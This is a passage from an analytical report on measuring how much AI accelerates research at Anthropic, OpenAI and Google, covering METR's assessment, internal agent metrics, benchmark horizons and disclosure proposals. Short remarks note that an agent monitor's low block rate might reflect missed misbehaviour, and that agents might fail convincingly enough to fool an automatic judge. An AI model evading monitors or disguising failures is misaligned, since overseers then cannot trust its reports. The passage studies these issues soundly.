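The result is somewhat more trustworthy because METR's team, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and because its conclusion went further than what Anthropic had told the public in August. A wish to please Anthropic or confirm their own expectations would more likely have led the team to a lower figure. But full publication would not have settled the argument. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were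 unsure how to combine them.

### The August risk report and the factor of two

Anthropic's public statement, which METR went beyond, appeared in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The company wrote that help from AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2."

METR read a private version that was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also considered it plausible that its overall speed-up exceeded a factor of two. METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

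METR's objection is sound, even though the public sentence was literally consistent with the estimate. If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.2, which would be small for this subject, there is about a 44% chance that the true figure is above two. Anthropic's belief that the estimate was too high would lower that chance, but it would still be higher than a reader would guess from "not yet". The indicator was at least the sort of early warning that METR (2026) had asked for in its review of the February report.

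METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the larger assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two judgments are compatible because such a threshold is meant to be crossed while the risk is still low.

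#### Twice as fast as what

"Twice as fast" can refer to two different comparisons. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes Anthropic's August statement as comparing the pace of its research with what it would be without AI. METR compared Anthropic's pace in 2026 with its pace in an earlier period. METR estimates that the company moves at 2.0 times its earlier pace and would move at about 1.2 times that earlier pace without AI. These estimates imply that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is less than double.

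Anthropic's policy uses a comparison closer to METR's. In Cotra's summary of the version in force since July, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already met both conditions.

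The first condition is stricter than METR's main comparison in one respect, because the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate, while METR's was an average over about a year and a half that included the slow stretch. If Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year for long enough to count, 29 would be only 1.6 times that. The second condition is easier to meet because AI only has to be a plausible cause, so even Tadepalli's share of less than half might satisfy it.

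In the week of METR's report, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It said this in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares in the United States. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

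The policy allows this because it counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Anthropic could therefore declare the threshold met without accepting METR's view of the July models or correcting its August statement. Acting on a forecast also makes sense because a warning is of little use after the event. But a forecast gives outsiders even less to check than a disputed slope would. They would need to see the scores Anthropic expects from its next models and later compare them with the results. METR saw forecasts for a future model, but the public has only Anthropic's statement that its expectations were high enough.

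## Measures of AI's work inside the companies

METR's estimated factor of 1.9 for Anthropic comes from the scores of finished models, so it doesn't show how much of the work AI did. Companies have begun to publish records of what their models do in the company's own research, which measure this more directly.

These records can be sorted into three groups by how close they are to a better model. Inputs are what goes into the research, such as the hours that AI agents run. Process measures, such as the share of tasks that agents finish, describe how the work goes. Outputs are the results, such as code, experiments and higher scores. In one week, a company's agents might run for 1,000 hours, finish half of their 400 tasks and contribute to one change that improves the next model. The company could lead a press release with any of these figures. OpenAI's November 2026 post on research acceleration,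 the most detailed account any company has given, is arranged under these three headings.

### Agent use at OpenAI

In an earlier post, from September, OpenAI valued its researchers' use of coding agents at the prices it charges customers and counted the agents' running time in eight-hour workdays. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) report the figures from the November post.

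| | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily use | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent workdays for each researcher's workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |

The last figure means that the average researcher had almost two agents running around the clock. It rose by 84% in about two months, while the median dollar value roughly quadrupled. Averages and medians can move differently, but OpenAI also cites shifts to more expensive models and changes in the agents' software as reasons for the higher spending. The dollar figure therefore partly reflects which models people chose. The $23,000 is a valuation at list prices, although Udinmwen (2026) describes it as a compute bill in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower.

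Running time doesn't distinguish useful work from wasted work. An agent stuck in a loop all night adds as many hours as one that finds the bug that was ruining a training run. Token counts have the same problem. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many, but that doesn't mean the legal department did 13 times as much work.

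### Success on delegated tasks

OpenAI also estimates how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. It groups the tasks by how long they would take a person and counts a task as a success only if the agent finishes it without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The September post used an earlier version of the method, so its figures aren't directly comparable. It did show that counting only unassisted successes makes a large difference, since more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. OpenAI also announced in the post that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher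 a few days. An unassisted success rate of 35% on tasks of less than a day is consistent with that announcement only because OpenAI defines an intern as working under human direction.

Agents' success varied greatly with the kind of work. EconoTimes reports that between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

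#### How a changed mix of tasks raises the rate

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. This alone could raise the success rate. For example, suppose agents succeeded at 80% of monitoring tasks and 20% of coding tasks in both March and October. If monitoring grew from 5% of the delegated work to 43%, and coding made up the rest, the overall rate would rise from 23% to 46% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI reported the same rise.

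In a more realistic invented example, the agents improve and researchers also send them more of the tasks they are good at.

| | March success | October success | March tasks | October tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring runs | 60% | 80% | 20 | 50 |
| Writing serving code | 15% | 25% | 80 | 50 |
| All tasks | 24% | 52.5% | 100 | 100 |

The overall rate rises by 28.5 points. With the March mix of work, the October agents would have scored 36%, so only 12 points come from better agents. With the October mix at both dates, better agents account for 15 points. OpenAI could publish this correction without revealing any task, because it already sorts agent use by type of work.

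The mix could also have shifted toward harder tasks. OpenAI wrote in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time. Comparing tasks of equal length removes part of that effect, but a three-hour task in October may still be harder than a three-hour task in March, in which case the reported rise would understate the improvement. Learning which tasks to delegate also benefits the company, even though it doesn't improve the model.

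#### Who judges success

In September, OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether tasks had succeeded, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 tasks succeeded, 40 failed and 20 were uncertain, the reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

An automatic judge can also make the success rate appear to rise when it hasn't. If agents succeed 30% of the time, and the judge rejects a tenth of the successes and accepts a tenth of the failures, the reported rate is 34%. If newer agents succeed just as often but fail more convincingly, so that the judge accepts a fifth of the failures, the reported rate is 41%. OpenAI's researchers still complain of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI, so convincing failures are a reasonable worry. But they probably don't explain a doubling of the reported rate from 23% to 46%, because the share of failures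 the judge accepts would have to rise by about 30 percentage points.

### Experiments, ideas and OpenAI's own index

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. The company warns that its available compute grew a great deal over the same period. Experiments also differ in size, so a researcher who runs five small experiments instead of one large one has not necessarily learned more.

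The number of requests for technical support is a less obvious measure but may be more informative. At OpenAI, posts fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for this support, and one team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel that took over the questions. Nobody had a reason to push this number down, so it is more trustworthy than a count that staff might want to raise. The drop shows that agents took over one kind of help, but OpenAI says high-level planning is still a minimal share of what the agents write.

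AI agents may be starting to contribute ideas as well as labour. The researchers OpenAI interviewed credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key pre-training insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. If agents do contribute ideas, a count of experiments will miss their more important contribution.

The last of the outputs is the OpenAI ECI, the company's in-house version of Epoch's index. Of the measures in the post, it comes closest to measuring progress itself, because trivial experiments and needless code can't raise a model's score. But like Anthropic's index, it combines every cause of progress, so its slope could stay constant while growing help from agents offsets some slowdown elsewhere. It also lags, because most of the growth in agent use came after spring and the models built with that help are only now appearing.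 The absence of a break in Epoch's public index in early 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what agents contributed in the autumn.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic reports the share of its research and development that AI does, rather than how often AI succeeds. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this share as one of three measures, along with how well a company oversees its agents and how it allocates its compute.

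IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and arranged them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people carry out each kind of task and how much AI takes part. A separate copy of Claude rated each kind of task on a scale by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI, to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. At AL4, AI leads, meaning it does most of the task from a broad request while a person supervises.

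In August Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, and none was fully autonomous. The Rundown AI notes that the percentages weight each task by human working time, so a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task.

One would expect Claude to rate Claude too generously, but the February figure limits how large this bias could be. If the rater wrongly placed one task in ten at AL4, it should have reported about 10% in February too, provided Anthropic rated both months the same way. Mistakes on borderline tasks are harder to rule out, because there may have been few such tasks in February and many in August. People could check a random sample of them. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access to monitor such metrics.

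The index can also jump when Claude's share of the work changes only a little. If Claude did 45% of the work on a quarter of the tasks one month and 55% the next, the share of tasks it "leads" would go from 0% to 25%.

Even if the 26% is accurate, it doesn't show how much faster people work. If the tasks that Claude leads took people no time, and everything else took as long as before, people would finish the work about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from the collaborative tasks, and the index doesn't measure how much time AI saves on those. The 26% is a share of all work, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on delegated tasks.

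Anthropic's oversight figures also need careful interpretation. In August a monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent actions. The rate could be low because the agents behave well or because the monitor misses most of what they do wrong.

### Naam's comparison of benchmarks and real work

OpenAI's task data made it possible to compare a time horizon from benchmarks with one from ordinary work. In November Naam, a technology writer, did this for OpenAI and Google. He converted a model's ECI score into the METR horizon it implies, then compared that with the task length at which agents inside the company succeed 80% of the time. He concluded that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do.

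The conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the frontier on 1 September. Naam's central estimates of the internal horizons are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, which makes the frontier horizon 133 and 177 times as long. But the 26.7-hour figure is for the strongest model available, while the companies measured the work of other models. When Naam uses the same models for both horizons, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, so the mismatch accounted for roughly three quarters of the original ratios.

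OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours stand for the two groups of tasks, METR's logistic curve passes through both points with these horizons:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are rough because they lie far outside the range of the data, but the one for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes. They are also consistent with his claim that the internal horizon has grown much more slowly than the forecasts. The horizon at 50% success grew faster, by 2.6-fold in seven months. That is one doubling every five months, which is not far from the pace on METR's benchmark. Agents therefore got much better at sometimes finishing long tasks, but their ability to finish short tasks reliably hardly improved.

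Google's account is more cautious than OpenAI's. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though some parts of the work are becoming automated with people still involved.

Agents can be useful even if their time horizon at 80% success is short. If a task would take a researcher three hours and checking the agent's attempt takes ten minutes, an agent that succeeds 46% of the time saves an average of 73 minutes per task. High reliability matters most when checking is slow or a missed error would have serious consequences.

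#### Three objections

One of the three objections Naam lists to his comparison is that the ECI may be the wrong starting point. The conversion is rough, and METR has few tasks long enough to test it at the high end. But five index points correspond to about one doubling of the horizon, and a factor of 33 is about five doublings. To explain the whole gap, the conversion would have to be wrong by about 25 points, which is more than the distance between GPT-5 and today's best public models.

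Another possible explanation is that Anthropic is far ahead. This could explain part of the 133, because the frontier model in that comparison need not be OpenAI's. It can't explain the 33, which compares OpenAI's models with each other. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so nobody outside the company can say whether its agents do better on real work.

The third objection, that some real tasks are impossible, is the most damaging. METR checks that its tasks can be done, but a researcher's request may depend on a missing file or a mistaken idea, so that no agent or person could complete it. If such tasks are equally common at every length, the October rates imply the following horizons for the possible tasks.

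| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 33 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 40% | 7.4 hours | 2.4 hours |

The matched benchmark horizon is a little over six hours, so if 40% of the tasks were impossible, the gap would shrink to less than threefold. Nobody has published the actual share of impossible tasks. OpenAI could estimate it by asking skilled people to attempt a random sample of the tasks that agents failed.

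Naam is more convincing when he attributes whatever gap remains to benchmarks' bias towards tasks that a program can score. He credits METR with trying to fix this bias in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. His comparison is good evidence that a benchmark horizon of six hours doesn't mean a researcher can hand over six-hour jobs and expect them to be finished, but the figure of 33 is a much less reliable estimate of how large the difference is.

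### Why surveys mislead

Researchers can misjudge how much AI helps them, so asking them can mislead, even if it seems simpler than reconstructing the effect from logs. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower.

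The result concerned models of early 2025 and no longer describes AI's effect on programming. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models speed developers up materially. But the follow-up trial could not measure by how much, because some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. For example, if AI saves a developer 50% of the time on five of ten equally long tasks and 10% on the other five, the average saving is 30%. If the developer withholds the first five, the trial measures a saving of only 10%.

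Agents that work in parallel cause another problem. When a developer runs three tasks side by side for two hours, each one takes two hours by the clock but only 40 minutes of the developer's time. A trial that times each task separately would find no gain over doing the tasks one at a time, at two hours each. The error in perception measured in 2025 therefore can't be assumed to hold now, and the method that exposed it no longer works well enough to produce a new estimate.

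Some companies ask about trade-offs instead of speed. OpenAI surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep frontier agents for three months. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The compute answer implies a gain of only 1.3 times under the formula Tadepalli uses, where progress depends on labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The two answers agree only if compute matters more than the formula assumes. The trade was also hypothetical, and what a team would miss for three months may differ from what it needs over a year.

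Such a survey still improves on the one in Anthropic's February report, which METR criticized for its size, coarse questions and framing.

### What eight times as much code means

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of making a frontier model into engineering and research. Lines of code are easy to count, but they mainly measure engineering.

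Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the eightfold rise would mean for a researcher's total output. His simplest model is

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5,

which suits someone who spent half their time on code before AI. If code rises eightfold and other work doesn't change, output rises by the square root of eight, or 2.8 times.

Kwa argues that the eightfold rise in code suggests the extra code is worth something, as long as researchers spend their time sensibly. If extra code were useless without a matching increase in other work, such as ideas to test, a researcher who began with half their time on code could at most double both, even if coding took no time. Kwa's estimate stays close to 2.8 under a wide range of assumptions about how well one kind of work substitutes for the other.

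It is much more sensitive to what a line of code is worth. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote more lines when they could use AI, by a factor somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6. Agents also make it cheap to write code that nobody would have bothered with before, such as an elaborate chart for a single meeting. Kwa's formula gives these results:

| What the new code is worth | Effective rise in code | Rise in research output |
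|---|---|---|
| As much per line as the old code | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 4.4 times | 2.1 times |
| The same, and half of the remaining code is worthless | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |

Kwa takes 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. He doubts that longer code explains most of the growth, because AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and output then rose to 5.8 and 8.0 times the old level within two quarters. This is a fair argument about wordiness, but it doesn't apply to code of little value, which may well have grown fastest in those two quarters. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. A commenter proposed that Anthropic take samples of code by people and by AI, have an agent delete every unnecessary line, and compare how much is left.

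#### From productivity to pace

Even a correct figure for researchers' productivity would not be enough to tell how much faster a company improves its models, because experiments also need compute. Under the formula with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, researchers must become 3.5 times as productive to double the overall rate of progress. If they became 2.8 times as productive, which is Kwa's figure, progress would be about 1.8 times as fast.

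Estimates of the gain needed to double overall progress differ widely. Anthropic estimated that Mythos made its employees four times as productive, and said that doubling progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or a factor of about 40. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this and guesses that making labour five times as fast would be enough. It puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's forecasting model at about eight.

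The disagreement may be partly about what the employees' factor of four measures. If someone finishes four times as many tasks, but many of them were not worth doing by hand, that person has not become four times as fast at the work that matters. If the factor does measure speed across all of a researcher's work, the formula implies that Anthropic has already more than doubled its pace, while Anthropic's own conversion implies an increase far smaller than a doubling.

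## Figures that would let outsiders judge the pace

Outsiders disagree about how fast Anthropic and OpenAI are improving their models, partly because they often don't know when a model finished training, which base model it uses or what it scored before post-training. A company could publish most of this information in one table. Even one missing entry can change the estimated pace a great deal.

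### A worked example

Suppose a company's public models score 150 in January and 157 in July on a capabilities index, a gain of seven points in six months, or 14 a year. The company also has an unreleased model, finished in August, that scores 165. Measured from January to August, the gain is 15 points in seven months, or about 26 a year. Someone who sees only the public models would estimate a pace just over half that.

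The figure of 26 points a year could also be wrong because it is measured from the first model's release in January to the last model's completion in August. If the January model finished training the previous October, the 15 points took ten months, and the pace is 18 points a year. Such delays are normal. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, and that Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. A six-week delay for the January model would lower the estimate from 26 to 21.

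The test may also have changed. Suppose the company replaced some saturated benchmarks in August, and the January model would score 154 on the new set. The real gain is then 11 points, or 19 a year.

Outsiders can also easily overstate the pace by comparing a public model at the start of the period with a private one at the end. If the company already had an unreleased model that scored 156 in January, its best model improved by only nine points in seven months, or about 15 a year. The rest of the apparent gain is the lead that the unreleased model already had over the public one in January.

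| What the outsider knows | Gain in points | Months | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two public models | 7 | 6 | 14 |
| The unreleased August model too | 15 | 7 | 26 |
| ...and that the January model finished training in October | 15 | 10 | 18 |
| ...or that the January model scores 154 on the changed test | 11 | 7 | 19 |
| ...or both of these facts | 11 | 10 | 13 |
| ...or that an unreleased model scored 156 in January | 9 | 7 | 15 |

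The same three scores fit a pace of either 13 or 26 points a year, and a more careful statistical method can't narrow that range without the missing facts.

### What a company would have to publish

#### Dates and base models

The date training ended lets outsiders distinguish the pace of research from the release schedule. A company should give separate dates for the end of pre-training and the end of post-training, because months can pass between them. Cotra and Denain plotted OpenAI's losses against release dates, so a base model that sat unused for six months would appear six months late on their chart. The rival explanation by gw also depends on a guess about dates, which OpenAI could replace by publishing two dates. The guess is that the gap between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 left room for another very large training run, which outsiders estimate takes three to four months.

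Outsiders also need to know which releases share a base model. Labels such as A, B and C would be enough. If two releases use base model A and the company tested them in the same way, the difference between their scores measures the change in post-training. Labels also keep people from counting one pre-training run several times, a mistake that makes a trend look more certain than it is. On METR's chart of Anthropic's models, dprkay had to infer shared base models from matching dates. A company should also note any extra pre-training between two releases, since it accounts for part of the later release's gain.

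#### Compute and scores by training stage

Figures for the compute used at each stage of training would help explain why a company sped up. OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have doubled their pace once. nostalgebraist points out that if the whole frontier had accelerated twice, in 2024 and again in 2025, it would now be moving at about four times its original pace. If Anthropic's doubling came from a late start on large-scale RL, its RL compute should have jumped shortly before its scores began rising faster. If its RL compute grew at a steady rate throughout, that explanation is much weaker.

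Without compute figures, outsiders may also credit better methods with gains that came from more compute. Suppose a model scores ten points higher than its predecessor and took four times as much compute, and that quadrupling compute has added six points in the past. Better methods then explain about four of the ten points. Epoch AI finds that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of such software progress by close to a factor of ten. Companies would have to define the stages the same way, for example by agreeing whether the compute that generates training examples counts as post-training. They should also list the compute used for experiments separately, because Tadepalli's explanation of Anthropic's acceleration depends on it.

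Scores before and after post-training show how much that stage added. Loss can't replace them because, as Kaplan noted, it doesn't depend on RL. Suppose one model goes from 110 to 140 in post-training, and its successor goes from 118 to 150. The successor finishes ten points higher, but its base model was already eight points better, and the gain from post-training grew only from 30 points to 32. If the successor had started from 111 instead, its post-training would have added 39. Outsiders who see only 140 and 150 can't distinguish these cases. All four scores must come from the same tests.

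#### Settings, attempts and uncertainty

A company should state the scaffold, the number of attempts and the computing budget for each score, so that readers can compare models tested under the same conditions. These conditions can affect whether progress seems to accelerate. WeirdML, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, allows a model only five attempts to submit working code.

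Readers also need to know whether a score is the best of many results or comes from a fresh run. In July, METR (2026) asked AI agents to improve the record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The aim was to find each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people are better value for money than the agent. METR estimated that people need roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their final programs, because the running record was the luckiest of many noisy measurements. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, and the horizons in the study ranged from zero to about $3,000.

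METR could not tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models on this contest, because neither company has said, though a yes or no from each would answer the question. METR expects such training to give an agent fast early gains that overstate its ability on new problems. But METR also lists it as a reason the measured horizon could be too short, so outsiders don't know the direction of the error.

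A score also needs an error bar. In Epoch AI's data on the 2024 acceleration, Gemini 3 Pro has an index score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the January and July scores in the worked example have 90% intervals of that width and independent errors, the public pace could be anywhere from about 4 to 24 points a year, and the pace up to the August model from 17 to 34. These ranges overlap, so the scores alone would be weak evidence that the company is moving faster than its public models suggest. The company should publish an interval for the difference as well as for each score.

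The size and date of an acceleration can be uncertain even when the data are public. Epoch estimates that AI progress accelerated by 90% starting in April 2024 when measured by its own index, but by 40% starting in October 2024 when measured by METR's time horizon.

#### Older and unreleased models

When a company changes its tests or its scaffold, it should rerun some older models under the new setup. The difference between an old model's two scores shows how much of an apparent gain comes from the change. Two or three models at different levels would give a better correction than one, because a new suite can affect weak and strong models differently. METR's new suite of January 2026, for example, lowered GPT-4's time horizon and raised GPT-5's. Outsiders can often rerun models that are still on sale, but only the company can run a model it has withdrawn.

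Finally, a company should publish scores for its unreleased models after a delay it states in advance. The rule should cover every model above a set threshold of training compute, including the disappointing ones. If the company could choose, it might reveal only successes to impress investors, or hide its strongest model when it fears regulation. With a fixed rule, outsiders can learn something even when the company publishes nothing. For example, if the delay is six months and no new model appears in December, the company finished no model above the threshold in June.

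### What the existing proposals ask for

Several groups have asked for more information of this kind, though mostly with broader aims. METR has published a proposal for keeping people better informed about the risk of losing control of advanced AI. That risk depends partly on pace, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but also on the models' behaviour and the quality of developers' monitoring.

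Cotra (2026), writing for herself and not for METR, makes a general case for publishing evidence in the essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, so companies and outside investigators should first produce much more concrete evidence. She argues that publishing it would let competitors learn from one another, which is hard to do privately for social and legal reasons. It would also let scientists outside the industry, who gain much less from speed, help set standards. Readers could judge the evaluators too, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra accepts that trade secrets limit what can be published. For example, METR's investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or the code.

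Cotra and Denain discuss what additional data would help interpret OpenAI's loss figures. Judging by the disputes over those figures, the most useful additions would be the dates when pre-training ended, labels showing which models share a base model, and losses on text other than OpenAI's code. Mowshowitz, writing on Don't Worry About the Vase, called on Anthropic, Google and other developers to publish their own losses. He doesn't mind if the figures aren't comparable between companies at first, because he cares most about how loss changes from one model to the next within a family. Anthropic published its loss curve four days later.

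Naam wants companies to compete on transparency, starting with Anthropic. He calls it irresponsible for Anthropic to make METR redact the most compelling evidence when the company expects AI to double its pace of progress. He thinks the public should get the information it needs to judge where AI is going, and that OpenAI has set the standard. The OpenAI data he praises would add agents' success rate on real work inside the company to the list above.

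Other proposals go beyond test scores too. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each. The framework covers both public documents and the private reports that some new laws require. In a comment on the US government's AI action plan, METR recommended measuring how far the leading developers have automated their research, and advised the government to prepare to require reports of training runs above some scale. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* lists benchmark results and survey data among the concrete information that experts want companies to share.

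The most radical proposal is the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, which Cotra (2026) describes in *Total research transparency would be nice*. Under this plan, the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI. Roughly speaking, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code and scaling curves, and could run the same experiments. Every figure on the list would then be public. But the plan relies on an arms control agreement that would remove much of the race, and with it much of the reason for secrecy, so it gives little guidance to a company that still has competitors.

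Under all of these proposals, companies would disclose evidence as well as conclusions, and the evidence would cover models used inside the company. The proposals differ mainly on who should see the evidence. Naam and Cotra want as much as possible to be public, while Charnock and colleagues also consider reports that only regulators would read.

### The case for keeping the figures secret

Anthropic redacted METR's assessment on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers, which is a serious concern. A rival can benefit from learning that a method works, even without the details. Suppose a company reveals that it moved a third of its compute from pre-training to RL and gained 12 points. A rival that was planning six months of experiments to find the right balance can now skip most of them.

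Figures that seem harmless separately can also reveal a lot together. If a company publishes its RL compute and its scores before and after RL, anyone can work out how many points the company gains per unit of compute. A rival that gains half as many knows that a better recipe exists and roughly how much better it is. If the company also publishes its training dates, the rival can tell when the company found the recipe and perhaps guess which new researcher brought it.

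The objection applies to safety as well as profit. People want to know how fast AI is advancing partly because they fear there will be too little time to make it safe. If the figures help every developer catch up with the leader, they shorten that time, and a leader with rivals close behind has less room to slow down. Publishing first also puts only the company that does it at a disadvantage, because its rivals learn from its figures while it learns nothing from theirs.

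Companies also seem to guard evidence about pace more closely than evidence about safety. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. By contrast, Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence in the assessment of acceleration. The two projects differed in other ways, but a company that objected to all openness would probably have redacted more of the risk report.

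Disclosure may sometimes harm companies less than they fear. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis when it released o1, and DeepSeek still released a strong reasoning model four months later. Competitors had already learned the most valuable fact from o1's existence, which was that large-scale RL works. OpenAI has also chosen to publish some figures, and Pachocki wrote that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed the concern about competitors. But he chose which figures to release, and a base-model loss reveals much less about a recipe than compute by stage would.

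### Ways to reveal less

#### Rounding and indexing

A company can keep its absolute figures secret by publishing an index. For example, it could set the RL compute of its first reasoning model at 1 and report later models as 8 and 20. This doesn't affect an acceleration factor, which is the ratio between the earlier and later slopes, because multiplying every figure by the same secret number changes both slopes in the same proportion.

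Readers can't use these figures to compare companies, because one company's 20 may be less compute than another's 3. They may also be unable to compare training stages. If pre-training and RL both start at 1, nobody can tell whether RL took 1% of the compute or half of it. The company can show the split by using the same unit for both stages, but the split may be the thing it most wants to hide.

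Rounding is less useful for scores. In the worked example, the public models' scores are 150 and 155 when rounded to the nearest five, so the true pace could be anything from zero to 20 points a year. Compute suits rounding better because it changes so much. Figures rounded to the nearest power of ten would still show a hundredfold increase in RL compute, although a threefold increase could be missed.

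#### Delay

If a company publishes exact figures a year late, outsiders can still reconstruct its past pace in full, but they lose early warning. At 26 points a year, a six-month delay hides 13 points of progress, and it would also hide any acceleration that began during those months.

Some delay is unavoidable even with a well-informed evaluator. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report appeared 16 weeks after 15 July, the date of the models it covered. At the recent pace of about 29 points a year, Anthropic gained about nine points in that time.

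Delaying the publication of figures protects a company best when the delay is about as long as the company's lead over its nearest rival. If the rival is six months behind, six-month-old figures mostly describe what it has just worked out for itself. The same delay would protect the company less if its lead were a year.

#### Combining several companies

METR's work with four companies shows that one evaluator can collect private information from competitors and publish a joint report. An evaluator could do the same for pace and publish only an average, but readers then couldn't tell which company had sped up and might not notice that any had. If one of four companies doubles its pace from 15 to 30 points a year and the others stay at 15, the average rises only to 18.75. METR's own acceleration factor shrank when METR included all developers.

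An average would also make causes harder to find. nostalgebraist's explanation depends on OpenAI and Anthropic speeding up at different times, which an average would make look like one long, gradual acceleration. An average also protects each company's confidentiality less than it seems to. In a group of four, each company can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the exact average of the other three.

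#### Showing the figures only to a trusted body

An evaluator bound by confidentiality can see exact, current figures without revealing them to competitors, and can give the public information it would not otherwise get. For example, METR read a private version of Anthropic's August report and was able to say publicly that it disagreed with the company about the early-warning threshold.

But readers then receive a judgment they can't test. This matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as much of it was at Anthropic. An outsider with a new explanation can't check it against figures that only METR has seen. A trusted body may also fail to think of the right question, which someone else could ask if the table were public. Cotra's argument about judging the evaluators is therefore strongest here.

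A company could combine these methods by immediately showing exact figures to an evaluator and publishing indexed ones, then publishing the exact figures a year later. The public would then have an early, rough estimate of the acceleration factor, and could eventually check whether the evaluator had judged the evidence well.

### Which figures to publish first

The ranking below is this report's own analysis and does not come from any of these proposals. It is based on how much each figure would improve an outsider's estimate of the pace or its causes, balanced against how much a rival could learn from it.

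| Rank | Figure | Value to outsiders | Value to rivals | Best form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
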